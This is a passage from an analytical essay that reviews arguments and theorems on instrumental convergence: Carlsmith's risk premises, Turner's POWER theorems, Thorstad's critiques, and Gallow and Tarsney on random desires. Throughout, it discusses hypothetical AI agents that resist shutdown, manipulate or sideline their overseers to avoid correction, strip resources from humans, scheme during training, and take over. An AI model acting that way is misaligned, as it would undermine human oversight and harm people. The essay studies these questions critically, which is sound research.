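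That answer is good evidence against one version of the worry, in which an AI does something terrible because it takes an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power. Carlsmith had already accepted in his 2021 report that capable systems would understand what people want. He thought the difficulty was getting them to pursue it for its own sake.

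### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's six premises concern agents that plan, understand how gaining power would affect their plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

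| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
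| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"High-impact" means more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Instrumental convergence bears on the premises about alignment and power-seeking. Thorstad explains that alignment is supposed to be hard because most useful goals would give an agent a use for power. With the other four probabilities unchanged, halving both of these lowers the total to about 1.3%, and setting both to 100% raises it to about 20%. The premise about disempowerment also depends on agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, since a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control.

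Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. On the other hand, an AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

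In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Assuming that people will be able to build such agents and will want to, while keeping his other four numbers, gives 9.9%, so reaching a figure close to his new estimate doesn't require a different view of convergence.

### When seeking power pays

Carlsmith later decided that he had left convergence too vague. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he asks what has to be true before an AI would "go rogue" (seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended). He argues that it isn't enough for some part of the AI's motivation to favour power.

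For the thesis to apply, an AI must make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough to finish, and consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no use for extra computers that would take an hour to hack into.

Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet these conditions, or come close, because companies want AI workers that can carry out a long project or help a business grow over five years. He sees no strong commercial case for agents that plan over unlimited periods. A system might develop such a horizon by accident, for example if it is told to avoid causing harm and takes that to include harm in the distant future.

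He is less sure that going rogue would be rational for these agents. That depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and on four features of the agent's motivation. Ambition (A) is how much it values the power it would gain. Inhibition (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. Failure aversion (F) is how bad a failed attempt would be for it, and satisfaction (S) is how good its best alternative is. Carlsmith describes these in words, but if p is the probability of success and we put everything on one scale, going rogue is rational when

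$$p\,(A - I) - (1 - p)\,F > S$$

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with ten million dollars, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 6 and S is 3. The left side comes to 1, which is less than S, so she stays in her job. She would hack the system only if her chance of success were above 64%. If she disliked lying and stealing enough to raise I to 7, she would stay even if she were certain to succeed, which is Thorstad's attitude to the bank.

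Most of these terms drop out in the classic argument for AI catastrophe, which assumes a superintelligence so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it need not worry about failure. It can probably find a route that it has no strong objection to, so I is close to 0. It then goes rogue whenever A is greater than S, however small the difference. Carlsmith concludes that only a very weak form of convergence is needed in this case. But an agent that objects to ruling over people at all would object to every route, because they all end with it ruling over people.

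Without such an advantage, the argument has to account for all the terms. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have the advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch for suspicious behaviour. He still expects humans, by default, to reach a point where they keep control only if they successfully restrict what their AI systems can do, or if those systems choose not to take over.

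### Indifference and oversight

*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online materials for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more confident case. It compares a superintelligence to a driver, who could be heading almost anywhere but will need to stop for fuel. Even if the superintelligence didn't hate people, it would have much the same aims as those on Bostrom's list, and it would also want to stop humans from building a rival that might take a share of the universe's resources. It wouldn't control the deadline for stopping a rival, which could push it to act early. It would also prefer plans that are fast and plans that leave few decisions to anyone else, since both are more reliable.

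Thorstad's point about multiple goals is weaker against this superintelligence. It may have millions of preferences, but by assumption happy, free, living humans are not the best way to satisfy any of them. At least some of these preferences are also open-ended, so more resources always help. In Carlsmith's terms, it has enormous ambition and no inhibition. The argument is strong if we grant those motives, and the dispute is about whether training would produce them. The If Anyone Builds It materials argue that current methods can lead to a huge variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. That is a reason not to count on good goals, but it doesn't show that none of the goals would include human welfare.

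Yudkowsky and Soares say that these strategies are useful for "almost" any goal, and accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. Turner and colleagues have tried to make "almost" precise with theorems about reward functions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Tarsney have tried to do so using randomly chosen desires or goals.

Concern for people might not remove every danger. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in human correction. The possibility that people will override it lowers its expected success, whatever the goal. If the goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat it, but the agent could still make an override less likely by influencing its overseers or making itself indispensable. A goal that adds up welfare across a population gives little protection to the few people who oversee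 the agent. If there are a hundred overseers in a population of eight billion, ruining all their lives reduces total welfare by only about one part in 80 million.

Clark concedes that this shows an incentive for the manipulation but doesn't predict that a given agent would attempt it, because the agent might decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The incentive can also reverse for an agent that is unsure of its own goal, since the people overseeing it may know something it doesn't.

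### Survival and the off switch

An agent that tries to survive will avoid shutdown. Survival is therefore supposed to be the convergent goal that makes it difficult to just turn a dangerous AI off, as people often suggest in response to these worries.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks what else must be true for this to matter to human survival. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent such requests, and is otherwise good at its job. Without the last condition the problem would be easy, because a useless agent can meet the first two.

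One missing assumption concerns the agent's other goals. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of value from the paperclips it could make by staying on, but lose 15 by defying a request to shut down, because it also values what people want. Survival would help it make paperclips but leave it worse off overall. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know everything it values, how much weight it gives each thing, and how it decides when they conflict.

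The argument also has to cover the unusual cases where staying switched on would lead to catastrophe. Many goals would suffer badly if humanity died out. An agent that wants to run an excellent hospital, for example, needs patients. Thorstad says the argument could cover these cases if we assume that agents place no value on human welfare or on what people want, or that their other goals often outweigh a catastrophe. These assumptions are much stronger than the claim that survival is useful, and they need their own evidence.

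A pure paperclip maker easily meets these conditions, so the argument works for the agent that made it famous. It may also work for some agents with better values. Thorstad's point about goals that depend on people assumes that the agent can foresee the catastrophe. If the hospital agent misjudged the consequences of its actions, it might resist shutdown simply because it had patients to look after.

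## Theorems about power and reward functions

To prove that agents tend to seek power, a researcher must first define what the agent can do, which goals it might have and what counts as power. Different definitions lead to different theorems, some about taking resources and others about keeping options open.

### Regions the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is one of the earliest attempts to formalize instrumental convergence, and was partly a reply to people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone. Its model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. More resources make more actions possible, and some actions produce new resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the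 highest total.

Suppose that humans live in one region and that the agent values all possible states of that region equally. The agent's only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns the resources it uses and also produces something new, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them.

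Their weakest theorem covers a cheap lunch that needs only resources left idle by one of the agent's best plans. In that case, at least one best plan takes resources from the region, though another might leave it alone. The next theorem shows that every best plan takes resources from the region if those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them.

A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. Let Δu be the difference in value, for the agent, between the best and worst states of that region. If taking the humans' resources gains the agent more than Δu in the other regions, every best plan still takes them. For example, suppose the agent can reach a total of 10 in the other regions without the humans' copper and 14 with it. The gain is 4, so the agent takes the copper if Δu is 3. If Δu is 5, the theorem doesn't apply, and the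 agent may or may not take it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which turns the cell into a permanent X, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the cells in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it cares about, it leaves at most one 0, because if there were two, it could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. So an agent that cares about a region may still rearrange it completely.

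The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the informal argument obvious. The theorems still show what a critic has to deny. Someone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to ignore us has to argue that Earth is not worth harvesting. This is hard to argue, since each square metre of land gets around ten million joules of sunlight a day. There is more energy in space, but the agent could take both. It would trade with us only as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

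The model's conclusions depend almost entirely on Δu, which it takes as given. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result of this kind is about how an agent trades one value off against another, and that it adds little to familiar discussions of such tradeoffs. The agent is also unrealistic because it finds the best plan however hard that is to compute, and because it stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death or self-improvement only crudely.

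### From visits to POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) analyzes options rather than resources. It uses a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

Their first step is to separate what an agent can do from what it wants. Imagine keeping a tally for each state. A visit at time t adds γᵗ to that state's tally, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. The list of tallies is the policy's visit distribution:

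$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the starting state, and **e** is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from its starting state to state A and stays there, the starting state's tally is 1 and A's is 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The policy's value is the sum of each state's tally times its reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state therefore describes the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

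Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An obvious measure is the value of the best policy from a state, averaged over many reward functions. They make two corrections to get the quantity they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the value of the best policy for reward function R, and the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions that the modeller chooses. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount weights on future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9, 99 when γ is 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, is the inverse of this sum, so multiplying by it turns the total into an average reward per step.

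### One shutdown state and three exits

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One shuts it down, putting it in a state called Off that it can never leave. The other takes it into a room with exits to states A, B and C, and it can never leave those states either. Each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

From Off, the agent collects the same reward for ever, so its value is R(Off)/(1 − γ). From the room, it goes straight to the best of the three exits and stays there. The formula gives

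$$\text{POWER}(\text{Off}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\text{Off})}{1-\gamma} - R(\text{Off})\right] = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{Off})] = \frac{1}{2}$$

$$\text{POWER}(\text{room}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max(R(A),R(B),R(C))\right] = \frac{3}{4}$$

The last step uses the fact that the largest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. Both answers are the same for every value of γ.

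Assume the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, so the moment it spends in the room makes no difference. It then chooses shutdown only if Off has the highest reward of the four states. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states. Off gets the 4 in six of these, and the agent chooses the room in the other 18, where one of the exits gets it.

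We can also get this result by swapping. Start with any ordering that favours shutdown and exchange Off's reward with that of one exit:

| | Off | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap Off and A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Enter the room |
| Swap Off and B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Enter the room |
| Swap Off and C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Enter the room |

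Each of the six orderings that favour shutdown leads in this way to three that favour the room, and no two lead to the same one.

The agent's choice depends on how patient it is. If the room itself has a reward of 0, Off has 0.8 and the best exit has 0.9, the agent enters the room only if γ is above 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A less patient agent shuts down instead of waiting one step for a slightly higher reward.

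### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues use "most" in the sense of this example. They take a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They compare the list to a set of voters. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many items on the list count for the claim as against it. "Most" therefore includes ties and means "at least half of those that count either way".

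An advantage of counting permutations is that we don't need to know which reward functions are likely, as we do when calculating POWER. If rewards in the example ran from 0 to 10, POWER would be 5 for Off and 7.5 for the room. If we were certain that the agent got a reward only for being off, Off would have the most POWER of any state. The count would still be 18 to 6 in both cases. But every permutation counts equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice. Much of the later dispute is about this point.

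"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results for every discount rate. The first is that states with more options have more POWER under most distributions over reward functions. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if we can relabel states, by swapping them in pairs, so that every useful visit distribution available from s′ matches one available from s. The proof uses the same argument as the table. Whenever a distribution over reward functions gives s′ more POWER, the swapped distribution gives s more, so at least as many distributions favor s as favor s′.

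The second result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose actions A and B each lead to a part of the environment that the agent can reach only by taking that action, and the part reached by A contains a copy of everything the agent could do after B. Then A is optimal for most reward functions.

The copies have to match step by step, and even our example fails this condition because the exits are one step further away than Off. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a looser version for perfectly patient agents. This version compares only the places where an agent can settle in the long run, and it implies that such agents tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay for ever. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single such state, so in those models optimal agents tend to avoid it.

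The theorem does not make shutdown less attractive than any other single end state. Off, A, B and C are each the best state in six of the 24 orderings. Most reward functions steer the agent away from shutdown only in the sense that most also steer it away from any other given state.

An optimal agent also doesn't always go where it has more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final states, and the other leads more directly to a place from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 on the first road and 2/3 on the second. But the second road is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for an agent that wants either of the shared states.

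These results assume an agent that sees the whole state of a finite world and acts optimally in it. Tarsney adds that they rely on a particular form of goal, a discounted sum of the rewards at each moment, so they offer limited support for a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. They also cover only a single agent, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

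### Agents that are not optimal

The swapping argument doesn't require an optimal agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies it to any procedure that turns an adjustable input, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the input can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every input that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger one, and these never overlap, the procedure chooses from the larger set at least n times as often. In the table n is 3, which gives 18 to 6. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that the larger set would be chosen at least as often as the smaller one.

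The theorem covers a wide range of procedures, including one that ignores its input and picks an outcome at random. That procedure would avoid Off three times out of four, but it would be odd to call it power-seeking, since it has no goals. The theorem is so general because it describes how choices are spread over outcomes, and it would hold whether or not anything was trying to gain power.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to argue that the tendency to seek power should grow as training methods improve. The player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An early learning algorithm called DQN can't train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm could also explore the next three rooms. If each item has a different positive value and the agent it trains stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more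 than the sword further on, so swapping their values sends the agent out. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. This is plausible because developers want training methods that can teach a system any task they choose. But a developer who can give a system any goal can also give it a safe one, and Turner and Tadepalli list an aligned AI among the cases where their results are not concerning.

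Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents still tend to seek power after training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training would be optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can never return to any state it saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards always gives another reward function in the set. If the agent cares enough about the future and there are n new states that it could revisit repeatedly, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for three such states and 99% for 99.

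Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. They list both as simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on whether they hold. The resulting probability depends mostly on the second assumption, which is also the less plausible one.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

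Thorstad raises three objections to these theorems. The simplest is that the argument for catastrophe needs the premise of catastrophic goal pursuit, and the theorems support a different premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to do so.

Seeking POWER doesn't necessarily mean disempowering humans. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to get what it wants, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also does better with more of it. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could remove some of the agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact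 with.

The best reply combines the two kinds of theorem. If an agent gains from keeping its options open, and resources open up more actions, then an agent that doesn't care about the human region has a reason to strip it of resources. This argument does lead to a catastrophic outcome, but only if Δu is small, which is a claim about the agent's values that neither kind of theorem supports.

I think Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit, but the more modest premise, that trained systems tend to avoid shutdown, would still matter if true. Developers make mistakes, and they rely on being able to switch a system off and fix it. A tendency to resist this would be a problem even if no system pursued world domination.

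### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection is that the threat seems too easy to fix. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states or stay in one, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three exits, there are 12 places to settle. Nine of them are in Dreamland, so settling there is optimal for 75% of the reward functions considered. By the reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect them to enter Dreamland.

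Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all nine states are much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer but points out that it abandons the counting. If nine similar states should count as one, we need a reason to count A, B and C as three.

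Dreamland would not pacify a paperclip maker. None of its states contains any more paperclips than the others, so adding them doesn't change what the agent wants to do. This shows that the first answer is bad and that the number of states a modeller happens to draw can't be what matters.

A better approach is to count only the differences that the agent's goal might depend on. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their work on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on which items the player holds rather than on everything on the screen. If goals depend on things outside the agent, such as paperclips or hospital patients, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome, and so does being off, because in either case the agent can no longer affect those things. An agent that stays active can bring about many different outcomes, so the room is again the better choice for most of these goals.

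This reply restores the asymmetry between shutdown and survival, but it assumes we know roughly what trained agents care about. An agent might instead care mostly about whether it does what its operators ask. When they ask such an agent to shut down, only two outcomes matter to it, complying and refusing, so having more options after refusing gives it no extra reason to refuse.

### When a count is evidence

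The last and most serious objection is that the theorems describe what would happen if we shuffled an agent's values, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would prefer robbery if the two values were swapped, but that is no evidence of what he will do. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more dangerous, even though 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values would then rank a crime highest. The earlier example used the same kind of count to favour the room over shutdown.

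The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values. Tarsney draws goals at random, which makes every permutation equally likely, but the draw is meant to represent complete ignorance, and we know something about systems that people have deliberately trained. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and say only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad replied in 2024 that results which ignore the designers show, at most, that designers should use some judgement.

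Turner's view changed a good deal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though not because of the theorems alone. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, Turner called the two papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours spent proving such theorems.

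One of Turner's two main reasons is that reward, in modern training, mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A network that learns this way needn't pursue reward, so the reward-maximizing policy may be a poor guide to its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote.

The other reason is that counting functions is a bad way to predict what neural networks will learn. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million such problems, and a function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost all of these functions are useless at addition, so counting them would have led us to expect the network to fail.

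The essay uses this example against a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific ones would lead it to behave well for other reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer. A reader replied that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. Some say they are counting settings of the network's parameters, or computer programs weighted by length. Turner answers that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to do that count. Carlsmith instead replies that the addition example shows training is more likely to produce some functions than others, but doesn't show that it is more likely to produce harmless goals. He argues that someone who has no idea which goals training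 tends to produce can reasonably worry that there are so many more ways for it to go wrong.

Carlsmith's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the count a starting point that even modest evidence about training could overturn. A small calculation shows how much evidence we would need. Suppose that training is w times as likely to produce a goal that ranks shutdown highest as one that ranks any particular alternative highest. With n alternatives, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is

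$$P(\text{avoid}) = \frac{n}{n + w}$$

Krakovna and Kramar's assumption corresponds to w = 1. If training favours shutdown by a factor of 27, the probability of avoiding shutdown falls from 75% to 10% when there are three alternatives, but is still about 97% when there are a thousand. Adding alternatives therefore raises the probability if w stays fixed, but not if w grows in proportion to n. Thorstad's example suggests why w might grow this way. People who learn not to hurt others do not learn it separately for each crime, so thinking of another crime doesn't make them more likely to commit one.

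A count of goals is good evidence only if training meets three conditions. Training must give the system a goal that ranks outcomes it has never encountered. It must settle that ranking one outcome at a time, rather than by teaching general lessons about obeying people or not harming them. If the system does learn such lessons, they must fail to carry over to the new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar's own example, from the game CoinRun, suggests that what an agent learns in training does carry over to new situations, though not always as intended. The agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. As Krakovna and Kramar say, the training data couldn't distinguish between the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end. But the agent competently pursued one of these two obvious goals, rather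 than behaving as if the rewards of all the new states had been shuffled. This counts against the assumption that rewards in new states are drawn at random. It isn't very reassuring, though, because a system could carry a harmful goal into a new situation in the same way.

It is also possible that training favours power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well in training because it would expect its supervisors to penalise it otherwise. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If that happened often enough, w would be below 1. At w = 0.25, an agent with only one alternative to shutdown would choose that alternative 80% of the time, and the case for expecting this would not depend on the number of alternatives.

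## Random desires and the ranking of power

Even if counting goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce, instrumental convergence might still hold for an agent whose goals we know nothing about. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney have tested this idea with general decision theory, which doesn't need the fixed states and discounted rewards of Turner and colleagues' theorems. Gallow concludes that the idea is mostly false. Tarsney finds some truth in it, but not always enough to predict what an agent will do.

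### How Sia gets its desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what it would choose if its desires were random. The number D(W) measures how well a possible world W satisfies Sia's desires. Each world is a whole history, so Sia can have preferences about what happens after it is gone.

Gallow draws these numbers under three conditions: every world has the same expected value, the values are distributed symmetrically around that average, and they are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes any other. Some of the results also require every value to come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

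A world also includes Sia's choices, along with their outcomes. Sia might prefer to keep calculating the digits of pi rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model that left out Sia's choices would rule out that preference.

Gallow's test for convergence is lenient. If Sia has n acts to choose from, Gallow counts Sia as biased towards an act when the chance of choosing it is above 1/n. With three acts, one that Sia has a 38% chance of choosing passes the test, even though Sia is more likely to choose one of the other two.

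### A single choice

Gallow proves that if Sia makes only one choice, then for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because reflecting all of Sia's values about their average reverses every preference, and the reflected values are just as likely as the originals. So no act can have a probability above one half of being Sia's favourite, regardless of how it affects Sia's survival or resources.

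With three or more acts, some can still be likelier favourites than others. Suppose one act leads to a certain world, another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, and another to any of four. Gallow measures how little an act A leaves to chance with

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A. This comes to 1 for the certain world, 0.71 for the two-way gamble and 0.5 for the four-way gamble. The expected value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, which tends to be middling, so a gamble over many worlds is less often Sia's favourite (and less often its least favourite). With normally distributed values, Sia chooses the certain world about 38% of the time, the two-way gamble 33% and the four-way gamble 29%.

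This bias gives little support to the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it would choose once it was smarter. Self-preservation may too, if Sia is so disruptive that the future would be more predictable without it.

### Choices that lead to more choices

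Most plans involve several choices. A "resolute" Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" Sia predicts what it will want at each later stage and takes that into account now. Gallow finds that both kinds favour acts that lead to more choices later.

Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has a 10% chance of taking the prize on the first day and a 90% chance of waiting. The same arithmetic favoured the room with three exits over the off state.

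A similar argument favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cared only about the prize, it would be indifferent when it already preferred a and would keep its desires when it preferred b. If it also cares whether its desires change, it compares one outcome (changing and getting a) with the better of two others (keeping and getting a, or keeping and getting b). When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

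Gallow expects this to hold for many other decisions, so it is the one item on Bostrom's list that the analysis supports. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) have since argued, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Why survival and resources don't qualify

A bias towards more choices can work against survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine rounds, there are ten plans, from stopping at once to playing all nine. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a 90% chance of playing at least once, even though playing all nine rounds would leave it only a 19% chance of surviving.

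Gallow is just as cautious about whether Sia would kill us. A future without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to bring it about would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict.

Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful, since pursuing it also has drawbacks. Some people had suggested to Gallow that these would be small for a superintelligence. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small for Sia is already assuming something about its desires.

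In the introduction, Gallow says we should not give better than even odds that Sia will seek survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. By the end, Gallow makes a weaker claim, that for most of these there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to seek them than not. The proofs support only the weaker claim, and Bostrom could accept it, because he said only that such means are useful in a wide range of situations.

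### The missing upgrade

A reader of the paper's draft objected that none of its models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue goals later, and a one-off choice has no later decisions to prepare for. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision rather than about one model, and that a resolute Sia in effect makes a single choice between whole plans.

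The reader proposed a world whose state is a list of 1,000 numbers, which Sia can edit in a million steps. An ordinary edit changes one number by 0.01. If Sia spends a step improving its technology, later edits change a number by 0.1. Gallow's result about pairs implies that Sia is as likely to prefer a particular sequence of a million small edits as a particular sequence that starts with the upgrade and continues with 999,999 large edits. The reader accepted this but asked whether the best of all possible sequences would include the upgrade. Almost all the best sequences could include it, even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either sequence in any pair.

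How often Sia's best plan includes an upgrade depends on how we draw its desires. In a much smaller version of the problem, Sia stands on a line and can move left or right, by one step normally or by ten if it has upgraded. There are two plans with the upgrade and two without. If all four results have independent values, as Gallow assumes, the best plan includes the upgrade exactly half the time. But if Sia values places close together almost equally, the two places it can reach without the upgrade are worth about the same. They then amount to one option against two, so the best plan includes the upgrade about two-thirds of the time.

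Other readers of the draft also thought that similar worlds should have similar values. Gallow defended treating the worlds' values as independent, calling it the most natural way to represent ignorance, and asked critics for a better one. Giving similar worlds similar values seems better to me, because under most goals, moving a single atom wouldn't make a world's value completely unrelated to what it was before.

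### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney also draws goals at random, but assumes less about them. The values of different outcomes need not be independent. Swapping the values of any outcomes must give an equally likely goal, the draw must not rule out any goal, and the agent can't value all outcomes equally.

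A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if, in a choice between two of them, such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. The claim has to hold for every way of drawing goals that meets the conditions. Tarsney tests four definitions of power against these standards:

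| One position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and more | Strict |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers all the same lotteries and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| It extends the range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

For example, suppose an agent can choose between a set containing options x, y and z and a set containing only x and y. If there are no ties, z is its favourite a third of the time, and it then takes the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent between the sets and picks one at random, so overall it takes the larger set two times out of three.

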